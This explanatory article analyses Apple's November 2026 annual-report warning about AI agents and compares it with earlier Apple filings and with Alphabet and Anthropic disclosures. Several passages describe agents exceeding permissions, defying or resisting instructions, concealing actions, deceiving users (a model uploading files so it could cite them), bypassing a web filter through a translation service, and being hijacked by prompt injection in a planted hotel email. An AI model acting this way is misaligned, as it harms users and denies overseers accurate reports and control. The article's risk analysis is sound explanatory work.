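# Apple's November 2026 warning to investors about AI agents

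## What Apple filed on 3 November 2026, and what a risk factor is

On 3 November 2026 Apple filed its annual report for the fiscal year that ended on 26 September and extended its warnings about artificial intelligence to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things, rather than only answering questions. Apple told investors that agents could enter systems without authorization, exceed their permissions, resist instructions, and conceal or manipulate information, and that such failures could damage its business. Apple recounted no incident involving an Apple agent, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Warns AI Agents Could Exceed Permissions and Trigger Hard-to-Reverse Actions* (2026), a news report from the same day.

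The warning covers both Apple's own agents and those from outside developers. Herrera (2026), in *Apple warns rogue AI agents could cause ‘unintended’ consequences for its business*, called them "rogue". The press uses the word for an agent that acts outside its instructions or permissions, regardless of motive. It applies to a program that misreads a date and buys the wrong ticket, and to one that hides what it did.

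The passage on agents is a small part of a long document. Apple also warned in the report that shortages of memory and storage components would intensify, and that demand for AI infrastructure had brought "constrained supply, extended lead times, and increasing costs". Apple's shares fell about 2% that day. Herrera linked the fall to the effect of memory prices on margins and to slower growth in services, not to agents.

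### Annual reports, quarterly reports and risk factors

Form 10-K is the annual report that companies listed in the United States file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. Sections 13 and 15(d) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 require the report, and the cover page of Apple's *Form 10-K* (2025) cites them. A 10-K contains a description of the business, audited financial statements, management's account of the year, and a section headed Risk Factors (Item 1A). The outside auditor's opinion covers the financial statements but not the risk factors, which the company's managers and lawyers write. The SEC does not approve the wording of the risk factors before publication, though its staff may comment on it later and ask for changes.

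Form 10-Q is the shorter quarterly report. Companies file three a year, because the 10-K covers the final quarter. The 10-Q also has an Item 1A, but companies only have to state material changes to the risk factors in their last 10-K. Anyone who wants to know when a warning first appeared therefore has to check the quarterly reports as well as the annual ones. Apple's last 10-Q before the November warning, *Form 10-Q* (2026), covered the quarter that ended on 27 June.

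A risk factor is a passage in such a report describing something that could make the investment lose value. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's instructions for the parts of company reports outside the financial statements, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it "speculative or risky". It must put each risk under a subheading that describes it and explain in plain English how the risk affects the company. The rule discourages including risks that would apply to any company, and a company that includes them anyway must place them at the end, under the caption "General Risk Factors". Standard wording that could appear in many companies' filings with little change is commonly called boilerplate. Smaller companies need not provide risk factors in their 10-Ks and 10-Qs, but this exemption does not cover Apple, which the SEC classes as a "large accelerated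 filer".

Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*, a page on a commercial data site, reproduces a typical example about international trade. In it, the company warns that tariffs and other controls on imports and exports "can materially adversely affect" its operations and supply chain, and that it might have to respond in expensive ways, such as changing suppliers or ceasing to sell the affected products. Risk factors usually link a cause to a harm in this way, with a verb such as "can", "could" or "may". Item 105 does not require the company to estimate how likely any of this is.

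Companies have reasons to list harms they think unlikely. In securities law, a matter is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its likelihood and the size of the harm. *Apple Q4 financials* (Evans, 2026) gives Apple's net income for the September quarter as $30.7 billion. If, for illustration, an event had a one-in-a-hundred chance of costing Apple that much, the expected loss would be about $307 million, and an investor might well want to hear about the event even though it would probably never occur.

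The threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to list more risks. Shareholders who lose money can sue a company for misleading them, and the company is usually better placed if it warned of the harm that occurred. A 1995 federal statute also shields many forward-looking statements if meaningful cautionary language accompanies them. Because a few extra lines of text may prevent years of litigation, the lists tend to grow. A risk factor is decent evidence that a company's lawyers thought the subject worth covering, but much weaker evidence that the company expects the harm.

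### How an AI agent works

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that takes in text and produces text in response. By itself, a model can recommend a flight but cannot book one. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to ordinary software that supplies tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching mail, opening a web page, running code or charging a card. The software gives the model a description of each tool. When the model's output contains a request for a tool in an agreed format, the software runs it.

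Take a traveler whose airline has canceled a Friday morning flight to Denver. The traveler tells an agent to find a way of getting there by Friday evening and to sort out the hotel. The work then runs in a loop:

1. The software passes the traveler's request to the model, together with the list of tools.
2. The model's output asks for a mail search to find the cancellation notice. The software runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model has received so far.
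3. The model runs again on the longer text, and its output now asks for a search of Friday afternoon flights. The software adds those results too.
4. Further rounds check the traveler's calendar, pay for a seat and send the hotel a message about a late arrival.
5. When the model's output contains no further request, the loop ends and the traveler sees a summary.

The software may have carried out a dozen actions from the traveler's one instruction. Each round builds on the earlier ones, so an early mistake carries forward. If the model takes the wrong date from the cancellation notice, the new seat and the message to the hotel will both be wrong but consistent with each other. Even if each of ten steps has a 98% chance of going right, independently of the rest, the whole task has only about an 82% chance. EconoTimes reports that Apple also warned that an early mistake can grow over a task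 with several steps, and that users may find a completed transaction hard to undo. A developer can make the agent stop for approval before it pays, but each stop makes the agent less convenient.

A permission lets a program reach certain data or perform certain actions. The agent in this example needs permissions for the mailbox, the calendar, the airline account and the payment card. A permission is often much broader than the instruction that prompted it. The traveler asked for help with one trip, but permission to read mail commonly gives the agent access to the whole mailbox, including messages from the bank and the doctor.

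This difference matters for reading Apple's warning because an agent can exceed its instructions without exceeding its permissions. Suppose it buys a non-refundable first-class seat the traveler never wanted, using a card the traveler allowed it to charge. The purchase goes beyond the instructions but is within the permissions. Suppose instead that it finds a password for an employer's travel system in an old message and logs in to that system, which nobody authorized it to use. Restricting which sites the agent can open would block the log-in but not the seat purchase. To prevent the purchase, the traveler would need a spending limit or a request for confirmation.

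Apple's control over an agent also depends on who made it. Apple decides how the software around the model works in its own agents and which actions need approval. A third-party agent is one made by another company that runs on or connects to Apple's products. 凤凰网's *苹果警告AI智能体风险* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying coverage by the American broadcaster CNBC, mentions two agents released in 2026, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse. Both carry out tasks autonomously and can email or alert a user when new messages arrive. Either would count as a third-party agent once a user connected it to an iPhone or a Mac. Apple's operating systems can refuse such an agent access to the mailbox, but once the user has granted access, Apple has far less control over what the agent does with the mail. The company told investors that it may have limited ability to supervise outside tools.

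Outsiders can also interfere with the task through prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. For example, an attacker could send the traveler a fake hotel email that tells any AI assistant to forward the guest's passport scan to a certain address to keep the reservation. The agent's mail search returns this message along with the genuine ones. The model receives the traveler's request and the emails as one run of text, and although developers train models to treat the two differently, the training does not guarantee that they will. If the model's next output follows the planted instruction, the agent sends the scan. The attacker does not need a password or physical access to the phone, because the agent already has permission to read and send mail. Apple warns in its filing that malicious inputs may alter an agent's behavior,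 and prompt injection is the standard example.

### The timing of the filing

Apple's annual reporting schedule largely explains the date. A company of Apple's size has 60 days from the end of its fiscal year to file a 10-K, and Apple took 38. It filed the previous report on 31 October 2025, 34 days after that fiscal year ended, according to the SEC's *Form 10-K* (2025) record. Early November was therefore a normal time for Apple to revise its risk factors, and the date alone does not suggest that something had just gone wrong at the company.

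A day earlier, on Monday 2 November, Apple (2026) had announced revenue of $114.5 billion for the quarter and a record $479 billion for the year. In the press release, John Ternus, the chief executive, listed the "all-new Siri AI" among the products Apple was taking into the holiday season. Ternus also held his first earnings call as chief executive that day. According to Herrera, Ternus called what agents can do "promising" but warned that people need to understand exactly how much access they are giving an agent.

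That advice addresses only some of the risks in Apple's 3 November filing. Understanding permissions lets a user avoid giving an agent the whole mailbox when it needs one message, but it is little defense against an agent that gets around its permissions, a possibility Apple also described to investors.

Agents had repeatedly made the news in the summer and autumn before the filing. Herrera singles out a summer attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. EconoTimes cites an October Associated Press report that Meta's Muse agent had given a buyer a user's home address without the user's knowledge.

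## What the warning says, clause by clause

Apple's warning first describes what AI agents can do and then how they may go wrong. All the English wording quoted below comes from Herrera's article in Fortune, which reproduces the central sentences. Other news reports paraphrase further parts of the filing.

### What agents can do and how they may misbehave

Agents "can take actions autonomously", Apple writes, and it gives four kinds of action:

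- Agents can interact with "internal or external systems". An agent checking a disputed invoice might log in to the supplier's billing site.
- They can execute or alter code. While trying to make a photo app start faster, an agent might rewrite the part that checks who may open a private album.
- They can send communications, such as a reply to a landlord about a lease.
- They can complete transactions, such as renewing a subscription on a stored card.

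"Internal" most naturally means Apple's own systems. On that reading, the warning also covers an agent that an Apple engineer uses to edit the company's software, so a failure would not have to involve a customer's phone. Apple also refers to agents "and other technologies", which extends the warning to software it might not call an agent.

Apple uses "may" for the failures, which are possibilities, and "can" for the abilities, which are ordinary facts. Any agent with the right tools can send a message, for example.

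Apple mentions authorization only once in its list of abilities, when it says agents may interact with systems that "in some cases they may not be authorized to access". Grammatically, those words apply to accessing systems, not to changing code, sending messages or completing transactions. The Chinese translation in 凤凰网's report based on CNBC applies them to the whole list. In its next sentence, though, Apple warns more broadly of actions "not directed, instructed or authorized".

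That phrase covers an agent that does more than anyone asked. Suppose a user asks an agent to find an hour for a meeting this week. Every afternoon is full, so the agent cancels a dentist appointment to make room. Its access to the calendar let it do this, but nobody told it to cancel anything.

Apple then adds "exceeding permissions, defying directions or resisting instructions". An agent can exceed its permissions by getting around the security measures that enforce them. For example, an employer's web filter may block a file-sharing site that holds a document the agent needs. The agent could give the document's address to an online translation service, which would fetch the page and display the text. The filter would record a visit to a translation service, so its administrator would have no reason to think the block had failed.

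Defying a direction can be much more mundane. Suppose a user starts a long job by telling an agent never to contact clients directly, and forty steps later the agent emails a client to ask for a missing figure. The model still receives the original instruction, but thousands of words have been added since, and its output no longer follows the instruction. An agent resists an instruction if, for example, the user closes a program to halt the work and the agent reopens it because the task requires it. This looks like a refusal to the user, but the agent's software may simply treat a closed program as an obstacle to the task.

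### Hidden actions and deceptive outputs

The clause that drew the most attention concerns what users and supervisors get to see. Apple writes that agents could "conceal actions, hide, withhold or manipulate information" or "generate inaccurate or deceptive outputs".

Concealing actions, withholding information and manipulating information are different failures. An agent conceals an action if it deletes the wrong folder, replaces it with an empty one of the same name and reports that the cleanup went well. It withholds information if it finds a refundable fare but shows the traveler only the non-refundable one. It manipulates information if it changes the date on a receipt so that an expense claim will pass.

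An inaccurate output may be a plain mistake, such as a misread departure time, while a deceptive one creates a false impression, for instance about how the work went or where a claim came from. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI shares new cases of 'concerning behaviour' in its AI*, describes a case OpenAI disclosed from its own testing, in which a model tried to put files it had created on the internet solely so it could cite them as sources. If the upload had worked, anyone checking the citation would have found a document that appeared to support the model's claim. This case shows that the behavior can occur, but only controlled experiments can show how common it is.

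Concealment can also make other failures more expensive, because most remedies depend on someone noticing the problem in time. Suppose an agent books two hotel rooms at $200 each but reports booking only one, and the hotel allows free cancellation until six in the evening. The traveler can cancel the second room for free if they notice it in the afternoon, but will owe $200 if they first hear of it at checkout.

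Developers have a partial defense. The ordinary software around the model runs every tool request, so it can keep its own list of what the agent did, separate from the model's summary. In the hotel example, that list would contain two bookings. Someone still has to compare the list with the summary, and most people use an agent to avoid that kind of checking.

### Malicious inputs and mistakes that grow

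The malicious inputs Apple warns about could include false data as well as prompt injection. For example, a fraudulent shop could publish hundreds of fake reviews for a kettle, and an agent looking for the best-reviewed kettle under $50 might then buy it. A filter that looks for planted instructions would let the page through because it contains none.

People fall for fake reviews too, but a seller can test versions of a page on a private copy of a widely used agent until the agent reliably picks the kettle. The same page may then work on the agent for many of its users.

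Apple also warns that mistakes can grow without any attacker. Longer tasks give them more chances to occur. If each step goes right with probability *p*, and errors at different steps are independent, then all *n* steps go right with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 20-step task finishes without an error about 82% of the time, and a 100-step task about 37%. The chance falls to a half at 69 steps. These numbers are an illustration and do not come from Apple.

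| Steps in the task | 99% per step | 99.5% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 61% |

Small improvements in accuracy per step therefore matter a great deal in long tasks. An agent that errs once in 1,000 steps completes a 100-step task without error 90% of the time, while one that errs once in 100 steps does so 37% of the time. In a task of only a few steps, a user would hardly notice the difference.

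Unlike the agents in this model, real agents can correct errors. If an agent tries to pay with an expired card, the payment system returns an error message and the agent can try another card. An agent that makes a mistake in one step out of 100 but fixes half of its mistakes in time has an effective success rate of 99.5% per step. Its chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%.

Errors in real tasks are also linked, as when one misread date spoils every later booking. In an extreme case with the same average of one error per 100 steps, 99 tasks out of 100 go perfectly and every step goes wrong in the remaining one. The success rate for a 100-step task is then 99%, compared with 37% under the simple formula. The formula can thus make long tasks look less reliable than they are. It also doesn't measure how bad the failures get, which is the main concern in Apple's point about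 early mistakes.

### Testing, reversal and other companies' agents

Agents that behave in "unpredictable ways", as Apple puts it, are hard to test before release and to audit afterwards. A conventional program usually does the same thing each time it receives the same input, but an agent may act differently on each run. This is partly because developers normally leave some randomness in the model's choice of words, and partly because the websites and mailboxes it works with keep changing. An agent that chooses among five tools at each of ten steps has almost 9.8 million possible sequences of tools, not counting the different inputs it could give them.

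Testers can only try a sample. If they run 1,000 representative tasks and see no serious failure, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about three in 1,000. If customers gave the agent ten million tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 30,000 serious failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about three million tasks without a failure. Even those tests would not cover an attack that nobody thought of when writing them.

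An auditor investigating a failure may be able to tell from the software's records that an agent sent a refund to the wrong customer, but not whether the cause was a misreading, a planted instruction or a fault in the payment system. Running the task again may not help, because the web page may have changed and the model may produce something different.

EconoTimes reports that Apple also warned about changes and transactions that are hard to undo. This matters more for some actions than for others. A user can usually recover a deleted draft from the trash and can often cancel a hotel room for a fee, but can't take back an email that someone has read. Agents also act quickly, so one that misunderstands a request to invite "the team" could write to 300 people before the user has read the first reply. For actions like this, asking the user for approval first protects them much better than an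 undo button.

凤凰网's *苹果警告* (2026) also reports Apple's caution about its limited control over third-party agents. Suppose a user lets an outside company's agent read the mail on a Mac, and the agent's model runs on that company's servers. Withdrawing the permission later does not bring back the copies already on those servers. Apple kept the caution in the filing even though it had announced changes a month earlier to Full Disk Access, the broadest Mac permission for reading a user's data.

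This clause may have the most immediate application. 每经网's *苹果发出警告* (2026), a Chinese report from the state broadcaster's finance desk, notes that Apple does not yet have a true agent product and plans to extend Siri cautiously. So for now, an agent that causes serious trouble on an iPhone or Mac is more likely to be another company's than Apple's.

### From an agent's action to a loss for Apple

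When an agent buys the wrong ticket, the traveler, rather than Apple, loses money, so the mistake matters to Apple's shareholders only if something further happens.

AI agents could harm Apple most directly by damaging its reputation. If an agent deletes a customer's family photos, the customer may blame the phone, even if another company made the agent. With enough use, some cases like this are almost certain. If agents performed ten million tasks a day and one in a million failed seriously, there would be ten serious failures a day, or 3,650 a year. A single failure with a sympathetic victim could be enough for a damaging news story.

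Apple is more exposed than most companies if the failure involves private data, because it sells its products partly on privacy. The Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that on the earnings call the day before the filing, John Ternus stressed that Apple cannot access the private data on users' devices and called this an important difference from other companies. He said Siri can draw on data such as contacts, communications, health records and financial information without anyone else seeing it.

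That protection guards against outsiders, including Apple. It does much less against an agent that already has permission to read the health records and send mail. Such an agent could attach a medical letter to a message for the user's manager even if all the phone's security features worked as designed. The user may then stop believing the privacy claims altogether.

Each safeguard makes an agent less convenient, so competition creates a risk for Apple whether it keeps its safeguards or removes them. If a rival's phone rebooks a canceled flight after one request while an iPhone asks for approval five times, some buyers will choose the rival, and Apple will lose sales even if no agent malfunctions. If Apple drops four of the five approvals to keep up, it makes the other kinds of loss more likely.

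Press accounts of the filing disagree on whether Apple links lawsuits to AI agents. According to the CNBC-based report from 凤凰网, agents that act unpredictably threaten Apple's business because they may expose it to lawsuits or damage its reputation. 每经网 connects lawsuits to third-party agents in particular. By contrast, in EconoTimes' *Apple Lists Legal Liability Among AI Risks* (2026), Apple lists legal liability among the possible consequences of AI-related problems but does not connect it to its separate warning that agents could act without authorization.

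The published quotations tend to support the EconoTimes account. Neither Chinese report quotes a sentence that makes the connection, nor does Herrera, but one could appear elsewhere in the risk factors. An explicit connection would make little practical difference, because an unauthorized act by an agent is an AI-related problem, and a general statement that such problems may lead to liability would already cover it.

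Courts have only begun to work out who is liable for what an agent does. In early August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in a case under the federal hacking law that a person, not the agentic tool, does the "accessing". Mike Masnick of Techdirt points out that the hard part is deciding which person. With a third-party agent on a Mac, the obvious candidates are the user who set the task and the company that built the agent. Apple would be a more plausible target if it had built the agent itself. The ruling does not make Apple liable for other companies' agents, but it leaves little room for the defense that only the software was responsible.

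### Changing rules and "superintelligence"

Apple also told investors that the rules on AI and superintelligence are still changing and that complying with new laws could require heavy spending, 凤凰网 reports. EconoTimes adds that part of this cost would come from adapting to differing legal frameworks.

If one country required companies to keep a complete record of an agent's actions for five years, and another required them to erase personal data as soon as a task was done, Apple would have to build two record-keeping systems or not offer the agent in one of those countries. Either choice would cost it money, even if its agents never made a mistake.

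Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best human minds at almost every intellectual task. 凤凰网 describes two passages in Apple's annual report that use the word. One is the passage on changing rules. In the other, Apple warns about ethical disputes over automation, AI and superintelligence, and about consumers' negative views of them, including a belief that these technologies are unsafe or harm society.

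Such a belief could hurt sales whether or not it is true. Parents who read about an attack by another company's agents might switch off the AI features on a child's iPhone, or buy a simpler phone. In both passages, Apple treats superintelligence as something that lawmakers may regulate and customers may fear. It does not announce that it is building superintelligence or predict when anyone will.

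### What Apple left out and what the headlines added

The warning on agents contains no probabilities or dollar amounts. An investor cannot tell whether Apple expects an agent to hide an action once in a thousand tasks or once in a billion, or whether the losses would be a few refunds or a tenth of a year's profit. Apple also does not name the agents it means, so it is unclear how much of the warning applies to the current Siri and how much to products that do not exist yet.

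Apple also makes no claim about what agents intend. The sentence describes how they may "behave", though readers could easily take "defying", "resisting" and "conceal" to mean that agents have plans of their own. The description fits both an agent that works towards a goal nobody gave it and an agent that leaves a failed step out of its summary because its training rewarded summaries that sounded successful.

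"Rogue" seems to be the press's word, not Apple's. Herrera's article always uses it outside quotation marks. For example, the sentence on concealment refers to agents that "go rogue" in Herrera's own words before quoting Apple. The Chinese reports use an expression meaning "out of control" in much the same way.

Masnick objects to "rogue" for a different reason, arguing at Techdirt that the agents in the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic did what people had asked, which was to reach a goal by any means necessary. On this view, the fault lies with whoever set the goal and the limits. The argument works well for an agent that bypasses a web filter to fetch a document its user wanted. Apple's wording also covers an agent that emails a client after its user told it not to, and the argument works less well there.

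Some of the other changes are small but all make the warning sound stronger or more definite:

- Herrera's headline has agents causing "unintended" consequences for Apple's business. In the sentence that the article quotes from the filing, "unintended" describes the agents' behavior.
- A subheading in 每经网 states that agents can access systems without authorization and modify code. Apple wrote that they may lack authorization "in some cases".
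- The same report's version of the concealment clause mentions deceptive outputs but leaves out "inaccurate" ones, so the most ordinary failure on Apple's list disappears.
- It also presents Apple as admitting that its oversight of third-party agents is limited, where 凤凰网's translation of the filing has "may be limited".

The reports also differ on how new the warning is. The CNBC-based article from 凤凰网 calls it a newly added risk factor, while Herrera and 每经网 both write that Apple expanded its earlier warnings about AI.

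## How the wording compares with earlier and other filings

By 1 May 2026, Apple had a separate risk factor on AI, but it did not mention agents. Neither did Apple's next quarterly report, dated 31 July. Apple therefore added the warning about agents after that report and no later than 3 November.

### Apple's AI warnings since 2024

| Date | Report | AI in Apple's risk factors | Agents mentioned |
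|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2024 | 10-K for fiscal 2024 | A sentence on harmful or inaccurate content, under product defects | No |
| 31 October 2025 | 10-K for fiscal 2025 | Sentences within broader risk factors, now also on copyright and personal data | No |
| 1 May 2026 | 10-Q for the March quarter | Adds a separate AI risk factor and a paragraph on cyberattacks that use AI | No |
| 31 July 2026 | 10-Q for the June quarter | Adds scarce computing capacity | No |
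| 3 November 2026 | 10-K for fiscal 2026 | Adds agents that act without authorization | Yes |

Apple's 2024 filing, which Quiver Quantitative reproduces beside the previous year's text, listed AI among the things that could go wrong with its products. In a paragraph that also covers faulty components and service outages, Apple wrote that AI features can increase safety risks, including "exposing users to harmful, inaccurate or other negative content and experiences". Four days before the filing, Apple had released the first Apple Intelligence features, which summarize notifications and rewrite text, among other things. The wording suits software of that kind, which can mislead users with a bad summary but doesn't send emails or buy tickets for them.

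In its 2025 annual report, Apple also connected AI to copyright and personal data, but still within risk factors on broader subjects.

The bigger change came in the report for the March 2026 quarter. Apple printed six risk factors in full and told investors that nothing else had changed materially since the 2025 annual report. In one of the six, which was about AI, Apple listed ten kinds of risk, including product liability, data privacy, cybersecurity, bias and the protection of minors. It warned that it might not find or fix every problem in advance, and that the results could include reputational and competitive harm, regulatory action and legal liability. The word "agent" does not appear in the six risk factors, although "artificial intelligence" appears 11 times.

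EconoTimes lists the same four consequences in its account of the November filing, so Apple probably kept that part of the May text. This would explain why Apple does not tie legal liability to agents in particular, because the mention of liability is older than the passage on agents.

In May Apple also added a paragraph on cyberattacks. Apple wrote that AI "significantly increases" the risks because attackers already use it to write targeted phishing messages, find weaknesses in software and produce deepfakes that get past identity checks. Large attacks could cause "cascading failures across interconnected systems" and disrupt critical infrastructure and markets. Apple added that AI systems can themselves be vulnerable, and that its own use of AI, or its suppliers', might expose it to more attacks.

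The danger in that paragraph comes from people who use AI as a tool or attack it. By November Apple was also warning about agents that cause damage without an attacker. The two dangers need different defenses, because better passwords and faster software updates help keep intruders out but do little about an agent that an employee has legitimately logged in.

In the July report, Apple extended an old risk factor about components to cover computing power. It warned that it relies partly on outside cloud providers and might not get enough capacity, which could delay new features or limit existing ones. Apple also updated its risk factor on outside software developers, where it mainly worried that they might stop making apps for its devices. By contrast, its November warning was about outside tools that it cannot fully supervise.

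The July filing comes closest to that worry in a passage on the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which requires Apple to open some of its technologies to other companies' products. Apple wrote that this increases security and privacy risks, and that such rules may lead it not to launch products such as Siri AI in some places. The other companies' products could include AI agents, but Apple did not mention agents in that passage.

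### What was new in November

The history in the table explains why 凤凰网 calls the warning new while Herrera calls it an expansion. The separate treatment of AI is new since the previous annual report, but much of it had already appeared in the quarterly reports, starting six months earlier. The part on agents is new even compared with those.

Other parts of the November filing are also older than the coverage suggests. Apple used the same words about tight supply and rising costs in AI infrastructure in its July report, where it also said it expected the shortage of memory and storage components to intensify. Herrera does not call these remarks new, but anyone who read only the annual report could easily think they were.

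Apple's May report already gave investors a general warning that covered many failures by agents. Sending a customer list to the wrong supplier would come under data privacy, breaking into another company's server would come under cybersecurity, and a lawsuit over a botched purchase might come under product liability. But none of the ten risks Apple listed in May adequately describes an agent that fails to back up a server and tells the engineer that the backup succeeded, or one that continues a job after the engineer has told it to stop. The warnings about concealment and resisting instructions are therefore the most substantial additions in November.

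In its 2024 report, Apple warned that attackers use techniques "designed to circumvent controls, avoid detection, and remove or obfuscate forensic evidence". In November 2026, it gave a similar warning about AI agents that it might use itself, saying they may get around security measures and conceal what they have done. Apple had previously used such language only about hackers.

### Why Apple may have added it

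Apple's filing schedule limits what can be inferred from the timing. Its next regular report after 31 July was the annual report, 95 days later, so investors would normally have seen the passage on the same day whether Apple's lawyers drafted it in early August or late October.

EconoTimes reports that on 2 October, during those 95 days, Apple wrote in an update for developers about Full Disk Access that greater autonomy for agents could increase the risks of that permission. So Apple was publicly discussing the dangers of agents at least a month before the annual report.

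The timing is consistent with Apple responding to the summer's incidents. Herrera makes that connection for the industry as a whole, citing the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Apple's wording also gives the idea some support, because it mentions agents that execute or alter code and access systems without authorization. That sounds more like those incidents than like a phone assistant making a booking error.

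But Apple was also preparing to sell a more capable Siri over the holidays. In 2024 its warning about AI content came within days of its first Apple Intelligence features, so a new product might again have been enough to prompt new wording. Either explanation would account for the passage appearing in the November report, so the date doesn't show which is right. Both could also be true, since a company about to give its assistant more access has a particular reason to pay attention when someone else's agents break into a system.

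Apple's lawyers may also have looked at other companies' warnings. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had both published their own shortly before. Law firms and in-house lawyers routinely read competitors' risk factors, partly because an omission looks worse if everyone else has mentioned the subject. Only Apple's drafts and internal correspondence could show how much each of these influences mattered.

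### What a change in wording can show

Comparing filings is a good way to find out when a company first gave a warning. It can also show that a warning has become more specific. Apple warned of "issues and failures" in May and of agents "resisting instructions" in November. The comparison is much less reliable for working out what has happened inside a company.

Lawyers revise these texts all the time. Between the 2023 and 2024 reports, Apple replaced "vendors" with "suppliers" in several places and "network" with "systems" in a sentence on security. It also went from saying that its security measures "may be vulnerable" to hacking and other failures to saying that they "are vulnerable". Among so many small changes, that edit is more likely to be tidying than an admission that something had happened, though it might look like one on its own.

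Apple has sometimes changed the tense of a risk warning because the risk had become a present problem. In 2024 it wrote that the semiconductor industry "has in the past experienced" high demand and shortages, which could recur. By July 2026 it was writing that the company "is experiencing" supply constraints and rising costs.

Apple still uses "may" to describe how agents could misbehave. By analogy with the shortages, this suggests that no agent had yet caused Apple a loss large enough to report. But an earlier case shows that "may" does not rule out problems that had already occurred.

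In December 2024 the BBC complained that an Apple Intelligence notification had attributed a false headline to it. The notification said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. The following month Apple suspended AI summaries for news apps. Apple had warned about this kind of inaccurate content six weeks before the complaint. In May 2026 it was still using the same sentence as in 2024, including the word "can".

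Apple's choice of tense seems to depend on how much an event costs the company, and not only on whether it happened. A shortage of memory chips affects the profit on every iPhone, while a false headline embarrasses Apple but costs it very little. An agent could therefore delete a hundred customers' photos without giving Apple any reason to change "may" to "has".

Comparing texts also cannot show what Apple's managers believe, because managers who disagree widely about how likely a serious agent failure is could all approve the November wording. A day before the filing, John Ternus described agents as promising. This does not contradict the warning, since a tool can be both promising and dangerous. On an earnings call a chief executive wants to sound confident about new products, while a risk factor has to cover what could go wrong.

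### How Alphabet and Anthropic describe the risk

Apple was not the first large company to warn investors about agents. According to Herrera, Alphabet did so in a recent filing and was more pointed about the consequences. Anthropic did so in its initial public offering prospectus, the document a company gives investors before first selling them shares. The prospectus became public in late October.

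| | Apple | Alphabet | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Annual report, 3 November | Report for the September quarter | Prospectus, late October |
| What the company reports as having happened | No incident involving an Apple agent | Agents acted outside their intended scope during testing | Models gained unauthorized access to real-world systems during security testing |
| Harm described | Damage to Apple's business and reputation | "severe or catastrophic" incidents, harm to human rights | Actual intrusions into real systems |

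In its statement, Alphabet reports that it saw unexpected behavior while testing its models, including agents that went beyond their intended scope. It also warns that the eventual result could be "severe or catastrophic security and societal incidents" or harm to human rights, though these harms are still hypothetical.

Alphabet also warns of harm well beyond its own business. Most risk factors describe damage to the company, but harm to human rights falls mainly on other people, though it could later cost Alphabet money through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. The published quotations from Apple's passage on agents mention nothing comparable. Apple did describe harm to society in its May warning about critical infrastructure and markets, but as far as the quotations show, it has done so only for attackers using AI, not for agents that act on their own.

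Anthropic goes further than Alphabet, reporting that its models reached real-world systems they were not authorized to access during security testing. Because this happened in testing, it does not show how often customers would see it in ordinary use. But the models got past the test's boundary, and other people's systems were involved.

Anthropic also told investors that an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. The estimate concerns misuse by people, not agents that disobey them, and it cannot include violations that Anthropic never discovered. Still, it shows that a company can sometimes quantify an AI risk, which Apple does not do in its warning about agents.

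### Why the companies' warnings differ

The most obvious explanation for these differences is that the companies do different work. Alphabet and Anthropic develop some of the most capable AI models and test them for dangerous behavior, so they would find more failures even if their agents were no worse than other companies' agents.

Suppose two companies have agents that seriously misbehave, on average, once in 10,000 tests. The first company runs 200,000 tests and can expect to see about 20 failures. The second runs 2,000 tests and has an 82% chance of seeing none. If both describe their results honestly, the first company's filing will be much more alarming, and an investor who concluded that the second company's agent was safer would be wrong.

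The type of document also matters. Buyers of newly issued shares can often sue over a false or misleading prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them, so it is safer for the company to disclose awkward facts. A prospectus must also introduce the company to people who have never received its annual reports. Anthropic therefore had more reason than Apple to describe past incidents, and it also had more of them to describe.

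Alphabet's tests may also be relevant to Apple's products. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Google's Gemini models and help power a more personalized Siri. If an agent built on Gemini behaves unexpectedly in Google's tests, one built on a related model could do something similar on an iPhone. The connection is loose, because Apple adapts the models and decides which tools and permissions they get. A model that can only set timers and read a calendar can cause far fewer kinds of problems than one that can run code.

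Herrera reports that Microsoft recently announced controls that detect and monitor agents, cut their permissions and stop them if they behave suspiciously. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that a company should guard against agents much as it guards against insiders, with controls outside the model. Both show concern about the same failures that Apple describes, but they are a product announcement and a public argument, not a risk factor. Microsoft also has a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem, because it sells security software to businesses.

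### How much of Apple's wording is standard

Apple's general AI risk factor from May closely resembles older ones from Microsoft and Meta. Microsoft had for years used a similar heading about issues with AI that may lead to reputational or competitive harm or liability. Meta included data privacy, cybersecurity, and sanctions and export controls in the list of AI risks in its annual report for 2024. Apple's list has the same three items in the same order.

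Jennifer Newstead may be a link between Apple's wording and Meta's. She was Meta's chief legal officer before she became Apple's general counsel on 1 March 2026, a role in which Apple's July report names her. The separate AI risk factor appeared two months later, in May. The timing does not show who wrote it, and companies often borrow each other's wording without such a link. But her move could explain the May change without any AI incident.

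One test for boilerplate is whether the text stays true when another company's name replaces the original. Apple's May risk factor would also be true in a filing by Microsoft or Meta, and, more surprisingly, so would most of what Herrera quotes from the November passage. Almost any company that uses agents could write that they "may behave in unintended or unpredictable ways". Apple specifies how an agent might fail, but not which of its products might fail or how it would find out.

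Alphabet's statement is harder for another company to reuse, because it would be false for a company that had not observed such behavior in its own tests. No other company could reuse Anthropic's revenue estimate. By this measure, Apple's warning about agents is more informative than its general AI warning from May but less informative than Alphabet's and Anthropic's disclosures.

### How many companies disclose AI risks

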